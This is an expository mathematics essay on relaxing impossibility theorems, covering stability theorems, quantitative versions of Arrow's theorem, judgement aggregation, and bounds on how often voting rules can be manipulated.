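# Approximate and Quantitative Versions of Impossibility Theorems

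## What it means to relax an impossibility theorem

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no object of a given kind meets a stated list of requirements. One of the oldest is the proof that no ratio of whole numbers squares to 2. Twentieth-century examples concern voting rules, ciphers, computer programs and formal theories of truth. In most of these, each requirement looks reasonable alone, but no object can meet them all.

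The requirements are also exact. Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem on voting, for instance, concerns rules that *never* rank the candidates in a circle. Someone running an election might accept a rule that did so once in a million elections, and Arrow's proof leaves open whether a decent rule of this kind exists. Quantitative versions of impossibility theorems address such questions by replacing a requirement with a *relaxation*, a weaker version that has to hold only approximately, or usually, or in the long run, or against opponents with limited computing power.

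In *Perfect Secrecy and its Limitations*, a lecture on cryptography, Barak (2010) advises anyone who meets an impossibility result to look for assumptions that could be relaxed. Barak then asks whether the relaxed requirement is still strong enough to be useful, and whether it makes anything possible that the exact one did not. The answer can be yes to the first question and no to the second. A cipher that leaked a minute amount of information would serve every practical purpose, but its key could be hardly any shorter than perfect secrecy requires.

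### Three small cases

No rational number squares to 2, but 7/5 squares to 1.96, 17/12 to about 2.007 and 99/70 to about 2.0002. Repeatedly replacing p/q with (p + 2q)/(p + q) gives fractions whose squares approach 2, so for any positive *tolerance* ε (how far a requirement may be missed), some rational number squares to within ε of 2. An impossibility *dissolves* when, as here, candidates can meet the requirements to within any positive tolerance, though not exactly. Smaller tolerances still require larger denominators. Since p² − 2q² is a nonzero integer, the miss |p²/q² − 2| is at least 1/q², so a tolerance of one in a million needs a denominator of at least 1,000.

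No real number satisfies x² = −1, and allowing an error smaller than 1 does not help. Because x² is never negative, it always differs from −1 by at least 1, and by exactly 1 at x = 0. The limit *survives*, meaning that every candidate misses the requirements by at least a stated amount.

Now suppose two people divide a cake and each wants all of it. Their shares a and b sum to at most 1, so their shortfalls satisfy

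$$(1-a)+(1-b) = 2-(a+b) \ge 1.$$

Either person can be perfectly satisfied, but only by leaving the other with less. This is a *trade-off*: we can come closer to meeting one requirement only by giving up a computable amount of another. Here the exchange is one for one. A trade-off is also a kind of survival, since the person with the smaller share always falls short by at least 1/2, but it gives more information than that single number.

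### The violation function and the compactness point

All three cases fit one template. Let C be the set of candidates, and let V(x) ≥ 0 measure how badly candidate x misses the requirements, with V(x) = 0 exactly when x meets them all. The exact theorem is the statement that V(x) > 0 for every x in C. The quantitative question is whether

$$\inf_{x \in C} V(x) > 0,$$

where the infimum is the largest number that V never goes below. If it is positive the limit survives, and if it is zero the limit dissolves. With several requirements one can keep a separate violation for each and ask which combinations are attainable; the lower edge of that set is the trade-off curve.

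The choice of V can change the conclusion. For the square root of 2, |p²/q² − 2| can be made arbitrarily small, but |p² − 2q²| never drops below 1, so someone using the second measure would conclude that the impossibility holds even approximately. Both measures are zero under exactly the same (impossible) condition, so the exact theorem gives no reason to prefer either, and the choice has to depend on what the approximation is for.

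For many sets of candidates, it is easy to show that the infimum is positive. If C is finite, the infimum is the smallest of finitely many positive numbers. If C is compact (in ordinary n-dimensional space, this means that C is bounded and contains all its limits) and V is continuous, then V attains its minimum at some candidate, where the exact theorem guarantees that V is positive. This argument does not show how large the minimum is. It also does not apply to the rationals between 1 and 2, because the sequence 7/5, 17/12, 99/70 converges to √2, which is not rational. If one admits only denominators up to N, the set becomes finite and the minimum is positive, at least 1/N², but it shrinks to zero as N grows.

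Voting works the same way. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) considers rules that settle each pair among three candidates by applying one fixed function to the voters' preferences on that pair. By Arrow's theorem, every such rule sometimes produces a cycle unless it is a dictatorship (a degenerate exact solution in which one voter's ranking, or its reverse, decides everything). If each of n voters picks one of the six possible rankings at random, there are 6ⁿ equally likely outcomes, so a rule that ever fails does so with probability at least 1/6ⁿ. That is about one in 60 million for ten voters and one in 6.5 × 10⁷⁷ for a hundred, which is too small to be a meaningful limit. A useful quantitative theorem gives a bound that does not shrink toward zero as the number of voters, sentences or variables grows, or else shows how fast it must shrink.

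### Stability theorems

Often V does reach zero, but only at candidates that nobody wants, such as dictatorships. The question is then whether a near-solution can be quite different from them. A *stability theorem* shows that anything that nearly meets the requirements is close to something that meets them exactly. So if every exact solution is objectionable, the near-solutions are nearly as objectionable.

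Stanisław Ulam asked for results of this type in 1940. His question concerned maps that almost respect a group operation, and D. H. Hyers partly answered it a year later, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Hyers-Ulam-Rassias stability*. Call f additive if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. Hyers proved that if f(x + y) and f(x) + f(y) always differ by at most ε, then exactly one additive function stays within ε of f everywhere. The theorem covers functions between Banach spaces, a broad class that includes the real line.

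Setting y = x in the hypothesis gives |f(2x) − 2f(x)| ≤ ε, so f(x) and f(2x)/2 differ by at most ε/2. The same step starting from 2x shows that f(2x)/2 and f(4x)/4 differ by at most ε/4, and so on. These differences add up to at most ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … = ε. Hence the limit

$$a(x) = \lim_{n \to \infty} 2^{-n} f(2^n x)$$

exists and lies within ε of f(x). It is additive because f misses additivity by at most ε at the points 2ⁿx and 2ⁿy too, and dividing by 2ⁿ sends that miss to zero. Rounding down is a good test. Rounding 2.6 and 3.7 down and adding gives 5, while rounding their sum down gives 6; the discrepancy is never more than 1, and the formula recovers a(x) = x, which is always within 1 of the rounded value.

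The result depends on the form of the tolerance. Brzdęk (2014), in *On Ulam's Type Stability of the Cauchy Additive Equation*, reviews the case where f(x + y) may differ from f(x) + f(y) by up to c(|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ). For p ≥ 0 other than 1, some additive function lies within c|x|ᵖ/|2ᵖ⁻¹ − 1| of f(x). The case p = 0 is Hyers's theorem, with c multiplied by 2. The multiplier is about 15 at p = 0.9 and about 145 at p = 0.99, and at p = 1 the theorem fails. The function x·log₂|x| (taken as 0 at 0) is a counterexample. It misses additivity by at most |x| + |y|, but its ratio to x grows without limit, so no straight line stays within a fixed multiple of |x| of it. For negative p, where the tolerance tightens as the inputs grow, f must be exactly additive, so the relaxation admits no new functions.

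### Distance between functions

Hyers measured closeness by the largest gap between two functions. When the outputs are labels, such as yes and no, or the names of candidates, the size of a gap means little, and the usual measure is how often the functions disagree:

$$d(f,g) = \text{the fraction of inputs } x \text{ with } f(x) \neq g(x).$$

The distance between two functions is the fraction of inputs on which they disagree, so two functions on the 1,024 ten-bit strings that disagree on 64 of them are at distance 1/16. The fraction normally counts all inputs equally, though another weighting is sometimes more natural. The distance from a function f to a class of functions is its distance to the nearest member, and f is *ε-far* from the class if this distance is at least ε. *Stability of Homomorphisms, Coverings and Cocycles I* (Chapman and Lubotzky, 2023) uses this distance to distinguish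 a function's local defect, the probability that it violates a rule on a random check, from its global defect, its distance to the nearest function that satisfies the rule everywhere. A stability theorem bounds the global defect by a quantity that goes to zero with the local defect.

The standard example is the linearity test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, a counterpart of Hyers's theorem for functions that map strings of n bits to a single bit. The test picks strings x and y at random and checks whether f(x ⊕ y) = f(x) ⊕ f(y), where x ⊕ y has a 1 wherever x and y differ. *Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates* (Alekseev and Filmus, 2025) states that a function that passes with probability at least 1 − ε disagrees with some exactly linear function on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The bound does not depend on n, so a function that passes 99% of checks disagrees with some linear function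 on at most 1% of inputs, however long the strings are.

Stability can also fail, as an example from Alekseev and Filmus shows. Let NAND be the operation that returns 0 when both bits are 1 and returns 1 otherwise, and apply it to strings bit by bit. The only functions f that satisfy f(NAND(x, y)) = NAND(f(x), f(y)) for all x and y are the dictators, which copy one fixed bit of the input. Now let f return "x₁ and x₂" when at most 60% of the bits of x are 1, and "x₁ or x₂" otherwise. Random strings have about half their bits equal to 1, while the NAND of two random strings has about three quarters. So f almost always acts as "and" on x and y and as "or" on their NAND, and whenever it does, the equation holds. With strings of 1,000 bits, the equation fails for fewer than one pair in 100 million. Yet f disagrees with every dictator on about a quarter of inputs or more. For each fixed string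 length n, any function that far from every dictator must violate the equation with some positive probability, but that probability can go to zero as n grows.

Alekseev and Filmus repair this by allowing separate functions for x, for y and for the output. They prove that every near-solution then lies close to an exact solution of this wider kind (here, "and" for x and y, and "or" for the output). Their theorem covers any fixed constraint on bits, including NAND. The required accuracy does not depend on n, but its dependence on ε is what they call tower-type, meaning that it involves a stack of repeated exponentials. The general theorem therefore settles in principle whether the impossibility survives approximation, but it gives very little information about practical tolerances.

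### What "approximately" can mean

Whether near-solutions are close to exact ones can depend on details that the word "approximately" leaves out. Two matrices A and B commute if AB = BA, and they nearly commute if the difference AB − BA is small. Hermitian matrices (the complex analogue of symmetric ones) of norm at most 1 that nearly commute are close to a commuting pair. *On Hastings' approach to Lin's Theorem for Almost Commuting Matrices* (2020) describes how the bound improved. To guarantee a commuting pair within distance ε, a 1979 result required a difference below 2ε²/(n − 1) for n-by-n matrices, while Lin's theorem gives a threshold independent of n. The implication fails for unitary matrices, which preserve length. *On almost commuting unitary matrices* (Dor-On, Hall and Kachkovskiy, 2025) describes pairs found by Dan-Virgil Voiculescu for which AB − BA shrinks like 1/n while the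 pairs stay a fixed distance from every commuting pair. The obstruction is the winding number, an integer assigned to each pair, which is 0 for any pair close enough to a commuting one and −1 for Voiculescu's. For pairs with winding number 0, the paper recovers a bound independent of n.

So a relaxed theorem has to name what gives way. Five things commonly do.

| What gives way | Exact requirement | Relaxed requirement |
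|---|---|---|
| Size of the violation | The miss is zero | The miss is at most ε |
| Frequency of the violation | It holds on every input | It holds on all but a fraction ε of inputs |
| Certainty | The method always works | The method works with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Time allowed | It holds from the start | It holds in the long run |
| Power of the opponent | It holds against any opponent | It holds against every opponent with limited computing power |

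The size of a violation is different from its frequency. A thermometer that always reads 0.01 degrees high has a tiny violation with a frequency of 100%, while one that is perfect on 99 days in 100 and wrong by 50 degrees on the other has a rare but large one. Both could be called "approximately accurate". Frequency is also easily confused with certainty. A procedure that learns a rule from random examples may always return a rule that errs on 5% of inputs, or it may return a perfect rule in 95% of runs and a useless one in the rest. The *failure probability* δ refers only to those useless runs, in which the guarantee fails altogether. A low frequency of violation also depends on who chooses the inputs, because an opponent who can choose them will pick from the bad 1%. A guarantee that holds "in the long run" allows any amount of error up to any given date unless it comes with a rate.

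### Feasible computation

Limiting an opponent's computing power, or one's own, requires a definition of feasible computation. The usual one is *polynomial time*. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps on an input of size n is at most some constant times a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. When n = 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, or roughly 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. The definition is crude, since an algorithm that takes n⁵⁰ steps counts as feasible, but it is convenient because a polynomial-time program that calls another one a polynomial number of times, on inputs of polynomial size, still runs in polynomial time.

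For many problems, checking a proposed answer is easy even though finding one seems hard. A completed timetable, for example, is quick to check for clashes. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists (that is, P ≠ NP), but nobody has published an accepted proof. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026), dated 28 November, still called this a major unsolved question. A result of the form "this task is NP-hard" is therefore an impossibility theorem conditional on P ≠ NP.

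NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can solve an NP-hard problem on every input, but one could still succeed on almost all of them. Mossel raises this objection to using computational difficulty as a defence against dishonest voting, because a proof that manipulation is hard for some elections does not show whether it is hard for typical ones.

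## Group rankings that are almost always consistent

Suppose three people rank candidates a, b and c, and the group decides each pair of candidates by majority vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet noticed that the result might not be a ranking. Mossel represents each voter's ranking in Condorcet's example by the answers to three questions (is a above b, is b above c, is c above a?), with +1 for yes and −1 for no.

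| | Ranking | a above b | b above c | c above a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a, b, c | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Voter 2 | c, a, b | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Voter 3 | b, c, a | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Majority | none | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The majority puts a above b, b above c and c above a, which is a cycle. If the comparisons of a with b, b with c and c with a are each recorded as a sign, a voter with a ranking never has three equal signs, so voters use only six of the eight possible triples. A group outcome is a cycle exactly when its three signs are equal. Cycles also occur in practice. *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (Koehler and Mossel, 2020) mentions cyclic preferences among three candidates for prime minister of Denmark.

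### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether some other way of deciding each pair avoids cycles. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the group's order of a and b to depend only on how each voter orders a and b, so opinions about other candidates make no difference. *Unanimity* requires the group to put a above b whenever every voter does. Arrow's theorem states that, with three or more candidates, any rule that satisfies both conditions and never produces a cycle is a dictatorship.

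The proof is short if the same function f settles all three pairs. Let x, y and z be the lists of the voters' answers to the three questions. A constant f always cycles. Suppose instead that f depends on at least two voters, say 1 and 2. Then everyone but voter 1 can answer the first question so that voter 1 decides between a and b, and everyone but voter 2 can answer the second so that voter 2 decides between b and c. Fix those answers, and let voter 1's third answer be the opposite of their second, and everyone else's third answer the opposite of their first. No voter then gives three equal answers, whatever voter 1 answers on a and b and voter 2 on b and c. These two answers don't affect z, so we can choose them to make f(x) and f(y) equal to f(z), which gives a cycle. So an f that never cycles depends on exactly one voter.

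If we drop unanimity and allow a different function for each pair, there is one more way to avoid cycles with three candidates. We can always rank the same candidate first (or last) and use any function of the votes to order the other two.

A rule that rarely produces a cycle need not be a dictatorship. For example, a rule can start from the fixed ranking a, b, c and reverse a pair only when every voter prefers the opposite order. This rule satisfies independence and unanimity exactly, and it is not a dictatorship. With 20 voters choosing rankings at random, it cycles at most about three times in a million. *Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) uses a rule of the same kind for a related problem and notes that the issue also arises for Arrow's theorem. If rare cycles are allowed, the impossibility therefore disappears as the number of voters grows, but only through a rule that almost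 always ignores the voters. A useful theorem has to replace unanimity with a stronger condition, such as requiring that each candidate have a substantial chance of finishing above each other candidate.

### Kalai's formula

*A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem* (Kalai, 2002) gives a formula for the probability that the group ranking is consistent. The formula assumes that each voter independently picks one of the six rankings of three alternatives with equal probability. The version here also assumes that the same function f, with values ±1, decides the group's preference between each pair.

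For three signs p, q and r, the expression ¼(1 + pq + qr + rp) equals 1 if they all agree and 0 otherwise. Averaging it over random votes, and using the symmetry between the pairs, gives

$$P(\text{cycle}) = \tfrac14\bigl(1 + 3\,E[f(x)f(y)]\bigr).$$

To compute the average on the right, write f as a sum of products of votes:

$$f(x) = \sum_S \hat f(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i.$$

Here S runs over all groups of voters, and the coefficient f̂(S) measures how strongly the outcome correlates with the product of that group's votes. Every f on ±1 strings has exactly one such expansion. The squares of the coefficients are the *Fourier weights*, and they add up to 1 because f² = 1. Let Wₖ be the total weight on groups of k voters. W₀ is the square of the average outcome, so W₀ is zero if the vote is balanced, meaning each candidate in a pair wins half the time.

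Of the six rankings, two give equal answers to the first two questions and four give opposite ones, so xᵢyᵢ averages (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3. Voters are independent, so a group of k voters contributes its weight times (−1/3)ᵏ, and products for different groups average to zero. Therefore

$$P(\text{consistent}) = \tfrac34\left(1 - W_0 + \tfrac{W_1}{3} - \tfrac{W_2}{9} + \tfrac{W_3}{27} - \cdots\right).$$

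A dictator's function is f(x) = x₁, with W₁ = 1 and no other weight, so the probability is ¾ × 4/3 = 1. Majority rule with three voters has W₁ = 3/4 and W₃ = 1/4, so the probability is 17/18. Direct counting confirms this, since 12 of the 216 possible sets of votes produce a cycle. As the number of voters grows, W₁ for majority rule approaches 2/π ≈ 0.637 and W₃ approaches about 0.106. Those two terms bring the probability to 0.912, and the exact limit, (3/2π)·arccos(−1/3), is 0.9123 to four places. Georges-Théodule Guilbaud found this value in 1952 without Fourier methods.

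The formula also shows why a balanced rule that rarely cycles must resemble a dictatorship. With W₀ = 0, any weight outside W₁ makes cycles more likely, with P(cycle) ≥ (2/9)(1 − W₁). A rule that cycles in 1% of elections therefore has W₁ of at least 95.5%. By a theorem of Friedgut, Kalai and Naor, a ±1-valued function with W₁ near 1 is close to one that copies or reverses a single voter's vote. Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, states Kalai's resulting theorem: there is a constant K such that any balanced rule for three candidates that cycles with probability below ε disagrees with some dictatorship on at most a fraction Kε of vote combinations.

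A voter's influence is the probability that changing their vote changes the result. Another theorem shows that, among balanced rules in which every voter has very little influence, majority rule minimises cycles in the limit. A balanced rule that is consistent much more than 91.2% of the time under these random votes must therefore give at least one voter noticeable influence.

### Bounds for all rules

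Kalai's linear bound fails without balance, which is a strong assumption. Keller's *On The Probability of a Rational Outcome for Generalized Social Welfare Functions* (2009) gives a rule under which each candidate finishes above each other one with probability at least η, while the probability of a cycle is smaller than η by an arbitrarily large factor.

Mossel's 2009 stability theorem removed the assumption. It shows that any rule that satisfies independence and rarely cycles is close to one that never cycles. The proof has three cases, depending on how much influence individual voters have. If two different voters have substantial influence on two different pairs, a quantitative version of the two-voter argument above produces cycles with non-negligible probability. If no voter has much influence, Mossel compares the rule with one that adds up normally distributed votes, and bounds the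 probability of cycles for that rule separately. In the remaining case, one voter dominates, and fixing that voter's ranking reduces the problem to the previous case.

Keller (2010) then greatly improved the bound in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*. In the table, ε is the distance from a rule for three candidates to the nearest rule that satisfies independence and never cycles. The number of voters is n, and C and K are constants that may differ between rows.

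| Theorem | Rules covered | Probability of a cycle is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow's theorem alone | All with ε > 0 | 6⁻ⁿ |
| Kalai | Balanced | ε/K |
| Mossel, main bound | All | exp(−C/ε²¹) |
| Mossel, bound for small ε | All | ε³/(36,000n³) |
| Keller | All | Cε³ |

Kalai's bound, Keller's bound and Mossel's main bound do not depend on the number of voters, so Arrow's limit still applies to rules that stay a fixed distance from the exact solutions. With k candidates, Keller's bound becomes C(ε/k²)³.

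The cube is the right power, up to logarithmic factors. In Keller's example, the group always ranks b above a. It also ranks b above c and c above a, except when a large majority disagrees, which happens with probability ε for each pair, so the outcome is usually b, c, a. A cycle occurs only when both exceptions happen at once. If they were independent, this would have probability ε², but a voter who ranks c above b is less likely than average to rank a above c, which lowers the probability to about ε³.

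Keller's proof gives the explicit bound ε³/50,000 only when ε is below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰³. For larger ε, it relies on Mossel's main theorem, and the bound becomes a constant of the form exp(−C′·2¹⁰⁵⁰⁰⁰⁶³). Unless C′ is astronomically small, Arrow's 6⁻ⁿ is a better guarantee than this for an electorate of eight billion. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) therefore points to Mossel's bound for small ε, which can be stronger for particular values of n and ε even though it shrinks with n. For 100 voters and ε = 0.01, it guarantees a cycle probability of about 3 in 10¹⁷, which is far more than Arrow's theorem alone guarantees but far below the 8.8% under majority rule. We know how the minimum probability of a cycle scales, but these theorems give no useful estimate of its size for unbalanced rules.

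### Voters who do not choose at random

Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan's *Elections Can be Manipulated Often* uses Kalai's theorem to bound how often voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. It calls the assumption that voters choose rankings uniformly at random "certainly unrealistic", but defends it as a natural choice for proving lower bounds. If another distribution gives every combination of votes at least a fraction q of its uniform probability, the lower bound still holds when multiplied by q. The same argument applies to lower bounds on the probability of cycles, but q can be tiny. With three alternatives, if each voter independently picks one of the six rankings with probability 0.15 instead of 1/6, q can be as low as 0.9ⁿ for n voters, or roughly 1 in 40,000 for 100 voters.

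It is better to prove the theorem again for other distributions, as Mossel did for independent voters who are as likely to hold any ranking as its reverse. The exponent then changes from 21 to 3 + 1/(2α²), where α is the probability of the least likely ranking. When α = 1/20, the exponent is 203. According to Koehler and Mossel, a later proof covers independent voters drawing from any distribution that gives every ranking a positive probability.

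That generality is less damaging to majority rule than it sounds. Suppose each of 1,001 independent voters has a 55% chance of putting a above b, and the same chance of putting b above c and a above c. Majority rule then returns the ranking a, b, c about 99.8% of the time, so it hardly ever cycles. This is consistent with the theorem, because under these votes majority rule is close to the rule that always outputs a, b, c. But this closeness is no objection to majority rule when most voters want that ranking.

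Correlation between voters can matter more. Koehler and Mossel study a model from statistical physics in which each voter's ranking, taken alone, is still uniformly random, but combinations with many disagreements between voters are less likely. A parameter β sets the strength of this effect. For three candidates and β below 3/4, the quantitative theorem survives with a bound that depends on ε and β but not on n. The probability that majority rule is consistent approaches

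$$\frac{3}{2\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{3}{4\beta-9}\right),$$

which is 91.2% at β = 0, 96.1% at β = 0.5, and tends to 100% as β approaches 3/4. Above 3/4, the probability of a cycle falls exponentially with the number of voters. Here the limit really does dissolve, because the model treats the candidates symmetrically and so majority rule does not favour any of them in advance. The pattern of influence matters as well as its strength. When each voter is correlated with only one partner, there is no threshold, and the quantitative theorem holds at every fixed β.

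### Relaxing independence

All these bounds assume that independence holds exactly, but many voting rules violate it to ensure they always produce a ranking. Borda's rule awards three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. If three voters rank the candidates a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a, then b wins with 12 points to 11 for a and 7 for c. If c withdraws, a beats b by three votes to two.

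Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, measure the severity of such failures. They remove each candidate in turn, rerun the rule, and count how many pairs among the remaining candidates change order. The score is 1 if nothing ever changes and 0 if every removal reverses the whole ranking; the example above scores 2/3, since one of the three removals reverses the remaining pair. On 1,070 Scottish local elections, Borda's rule scored best of the five rules they tested, ahead of plurality voting and the single transferable vote. They also restate Arrow's theorem using these scores, but their version requires a perfect independence score on every set of votes, so it does not apply to a rule that always scores 0.99.

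A theorem by Falik and Friedgut (2012), in *Between Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, does allow violations. It requires a consistent group ranking but relaxes a variant of independence, in which a candidate's position in the group ranking may depend only on the positions that voters give that candidate. If the violation rate, summed over all voters and candidates, is at most ε, then the rule is within a constant times m⁸ε of a dictatorship (possibly with the positions permuted) or a constant rule, where m is the number of candidates. This condition is hard to meet because the rate is summed over voters. Under Borda's rule with n voters and random votes, one voter changes the outcome with probability of order 1/√n, so the total grows like √n and the theorem does not apply. In 2010, Keller listed the problem of bounding cycles in terms of a rule's distance from Arrow's own independence condition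 as open.

### Judgements and classifications

Groups also combine yes-or-no judgements. Suppose a court must rule against C exactly when it rules against both A and B. One judge rules against both, another only against A, and the third only against B. A majority rules against A and a majority rules against B, but only the first judge rules against C. List and Pettit proved that if the same non-constant function of the judges' votes decides every issue, and the court's rulings always meet this condition, then the function must be an oligarchy, meaning that the court rules against a party only when every member of some fixed group does.

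Suppose that f respects the law with probability 1 − ε when the judges' opinions on A and B are uniformly random. Ilan Nehama showed that f is then within a constant times (nε)^(1/3) of an oligarchy or a constant function. With 1,000 judges and ε = 1/1,000, nε is 1 and the bound does not restrict f. *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2019) removed the dependence on n, so a rule that nearly always respects the law is nearly an oligarchy or a constant function for any number of judges. When opinions are random, an oligarchy of ten judges rules against a party in only one of 1,024 cases on average, so a large oligarchy is itself almost constant. Kalai's method does not transfer directly, because it relies on the products of votes being uncorrelated, and oligarchies are correlated with one another.

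They also weaken the law itself. Now the court rarely rules against C without ruling against both A and B, and when it rules against both, it rules against C with at least some fixed probability. If adding votes against a party never helps that party, the outcome is still close to one that depends on a bounded number of judges.

Filmus proves a similar result for classification. Each voter assigns m objects to n categories, leaving none empty, and the group decides object by object. If the group's result leaves a category empty only rarely, and no object goes to the same category almost every time, then the rule is close to copying one voter, perhaps with the categories relabelled. The threshold for "rarely" does not depend on the number of voters. The theorem excludes the case of two objects and two categories, where majority voting by an odd number of people always fills both categories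 because each voter puts the two objects in different ones.

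## How often a vote can be manipulated

A rule that only has to choose a winner, not a full ranking, can do so despite cycles, but a voter may then be able to get a better winner by lying. A *profile* is a complete list of the voters' rankings. A rule is *manipulable* at a profile if some voter, whose ranking there is sincere, could get a winner they prefer by submitting a different ranking while everyone else's ballot stays the same. A rule is *strategy-proof* if it is not manipulable at any profile.

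Plurality, which elects the candidate with the most first places, is not strategy-proof. Suppose two voters rank the candidates a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a, with ties going to the alphabetically earlier candidate. Then a and b tie with two first places each, and a wins. This is the worst result for the last voter, who could have made b win by three votes to two by ranking b first.

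A voter can also manipulate the outcome by lying about the lower places on the ballot. Mossel gives an example with a Borda count, in which the candidate with the lowest sum of ranks wins. If two voters submit a, b, c, d and c, a, d, b, then a wins with a total of 3, against 4 for c. If the second voter instead submits c, d, b, a, the total for a rises to 5 and c wins.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that such examples are unavoidable. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* states that any rule that can elect at least three candidates is manipulable, unless the winner depends on only one voter's ranking. The strategy-proof rules are therefore those in which either one voter gets their favourite from some fixed list of candidates, or only two candidates can ever win and moving the winner up a ballot never makes them lose.

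### Hiding manipulations behind hard computations

The theorem shows that voters can sometimes gain by lying, but they might be unable to find a lie that helps them. In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick constructed a voting rule for which finding such a lie is NP-hard. Bartholdi and Orlin then proved the same for the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers that candidate's ballots to the voters' next choices. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) restates the reasoning behind this work, that manipulation is a real threat only if the manipulator can easily compute what to do.

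Computational hardness can stop a lone voter from manipulating an election only when there are many candidates. A voter who knows the other ballots can try every possible ranking, and there are only 24 rankings of four candidates, compared with about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of 20. Other papers showed that coordinating a coalition's ballots can be NP-hard even when the number of candidates is fixed.

A more serious problem is that NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. The hard elections might all be contrived, with thousands of candidates and carefully balanced votes, while a simple program finds a manipulation in nearly all the others. Several researchers found that particular rules are easy to manipulate in typical elections, though most of these results were about coalitions. Some other rule might still be hard to manipulate, so the next step was to look for a theorem about all rules.

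### Three theorems

All three theorems below assume that voters choose their rankings independently and uniformly at random, as in most of the quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem. Friedgut, Kalai, Keller and Nisan dealt with three candidates in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*. Let Mᵢ be the probability that a random replacement for voter i's ballot is a profitable lie. If a rule is at least ε-far from every dictatorship and from every rule that elects at most two candidates, then

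$$M_1 + M_2 + \cdots + M_n \ge C\varepsilon^6.$$

A rule is *neutral* if renaming the candidates just renames the winner. For neutral rules the bound improves to C′ε². Dividing by n gives the probability that a random lie by a random voter succeeds. The constant C′ has a reasonable size, but C is extremely small.

The exponents come from quantitative Arrow theorems. We can compare a and c by fixing every voter's preference between them and inserting b at random into each ranking. The group ranks a above c if the voting rule then elects a more often than c. This way of ranking pairs satisfies independence. If it produces a cycle at a profile where the voting rule elects a, then some candidate, say c, beats a in the cycle. The rule therefore elects a at this profile even though it elects c more often than a when voters have these preferences between the two.

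Such exceptions are rare if profitable lies are rare. Suppose a voter moves b without changing their order of a and c, and this changes the winner from a to c. The voter prefers the same one of these two winners in both rankings, so if their sincere ranking elects the other, they profit by submitting the false one. Extending this to all voters at once is harder, because the winner may change from a to b and then to c. The paper shows that redrawing everyone's placement of b changes the winner from a to c with probability at most 6ΣMᵢ, so the probability of a cycle is at most 3√(6ΣMᵢ). Keller's lower bound on the probability of a cycle is of order ε³, and Kalai's bound for balanced rules is of order ε. Squaring these gives lower bounds on ΣMᵢ of order ε⁶ and ε², respectively.

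For four or more candidates, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, showed that a neutral rule with n voters and q candidates that is ε-far from every dictatorship is manipulable at a random profile with probability at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{10^4\, n^3 q^{30}}.$$

They also showed that even a crude lie succeeds with non-negligible probability. If we pick a random voter and randomly rearrange four adjacent candidates on their ballot, the voter gains with probability at least ε²/(10⁹n⁴q³⁴).

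Neutrality is a strong assumption. Most voting rules are *anonymous*, meaning that they treat all voters alike, but for some combinations of n and q, no rule is both anonymous and neutral. For example, suppose there are two voters and two candidates, and each voter prefers a different candidate. If the voters swap ballots, anonymity requires the winner to stay the same, but neutrality requires the winner to change. No such rule exists for 100 voters and four candidates either. Neutrality also excludes elections with an ineligible candidate on the ballot. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, mention a dead man who received 828 votes in a 2010 election for the New York State Senate.

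Their theorem has no such restriction. Any rule for at least three candidates that is ε-far from every strategy-proof rule is manipulable at a random profile with probability at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon^{15}}{10^{39}\, n^{67} q^{166}}.$$

### Where three outcomes meet

The proofs for four or more candidates are geometric. Each profile is a point, and two points are joined if they differ in only one voter's ballot. A voting rule divides the points into regions, one for each winner. Every manipulable profile lies on a border between regions, because a voter gains nothing from a lie that doesn't change the winner. But not every profile on a border is manipulable. In a majority vote between two candidates, a voter on the winning side may be able to change the result, but has no reason to.

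Isaksson and colleagues first show that at least two borders are large. Suppose a rule for n voters and q candidates is ε-far from depending on one voter and from electing at most two candidates. Then for some voter and some pair of candidates a and b, redrawing that voter's ballot at random changes the winner from a to b with probability at least 2ε/(nq²(q − 1)). The same holds for a different voter and a different pair of candidates. With 100 voters, four candidates and ε = 0.1, this lower bound is about 1 in 24,000.

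Suppose two such borders meet at a profile where voter 1 can change the winner from a to b and voter 2 can change it from a to c. With the other ballots fixed, we have a two-voter rule that can elect three candidates and depends on both voters. The exact Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem says this smaller rule is manipulable, so the full rule is manipulable at some profile that differs from the original only in the first two ballots. There are (q!)² ways to fill in two ballots, so each manipulable profile accounts for at most (q!)² profiles where these borders meet. If the borders meet often, manipulable profiles therefore can't be too rare.

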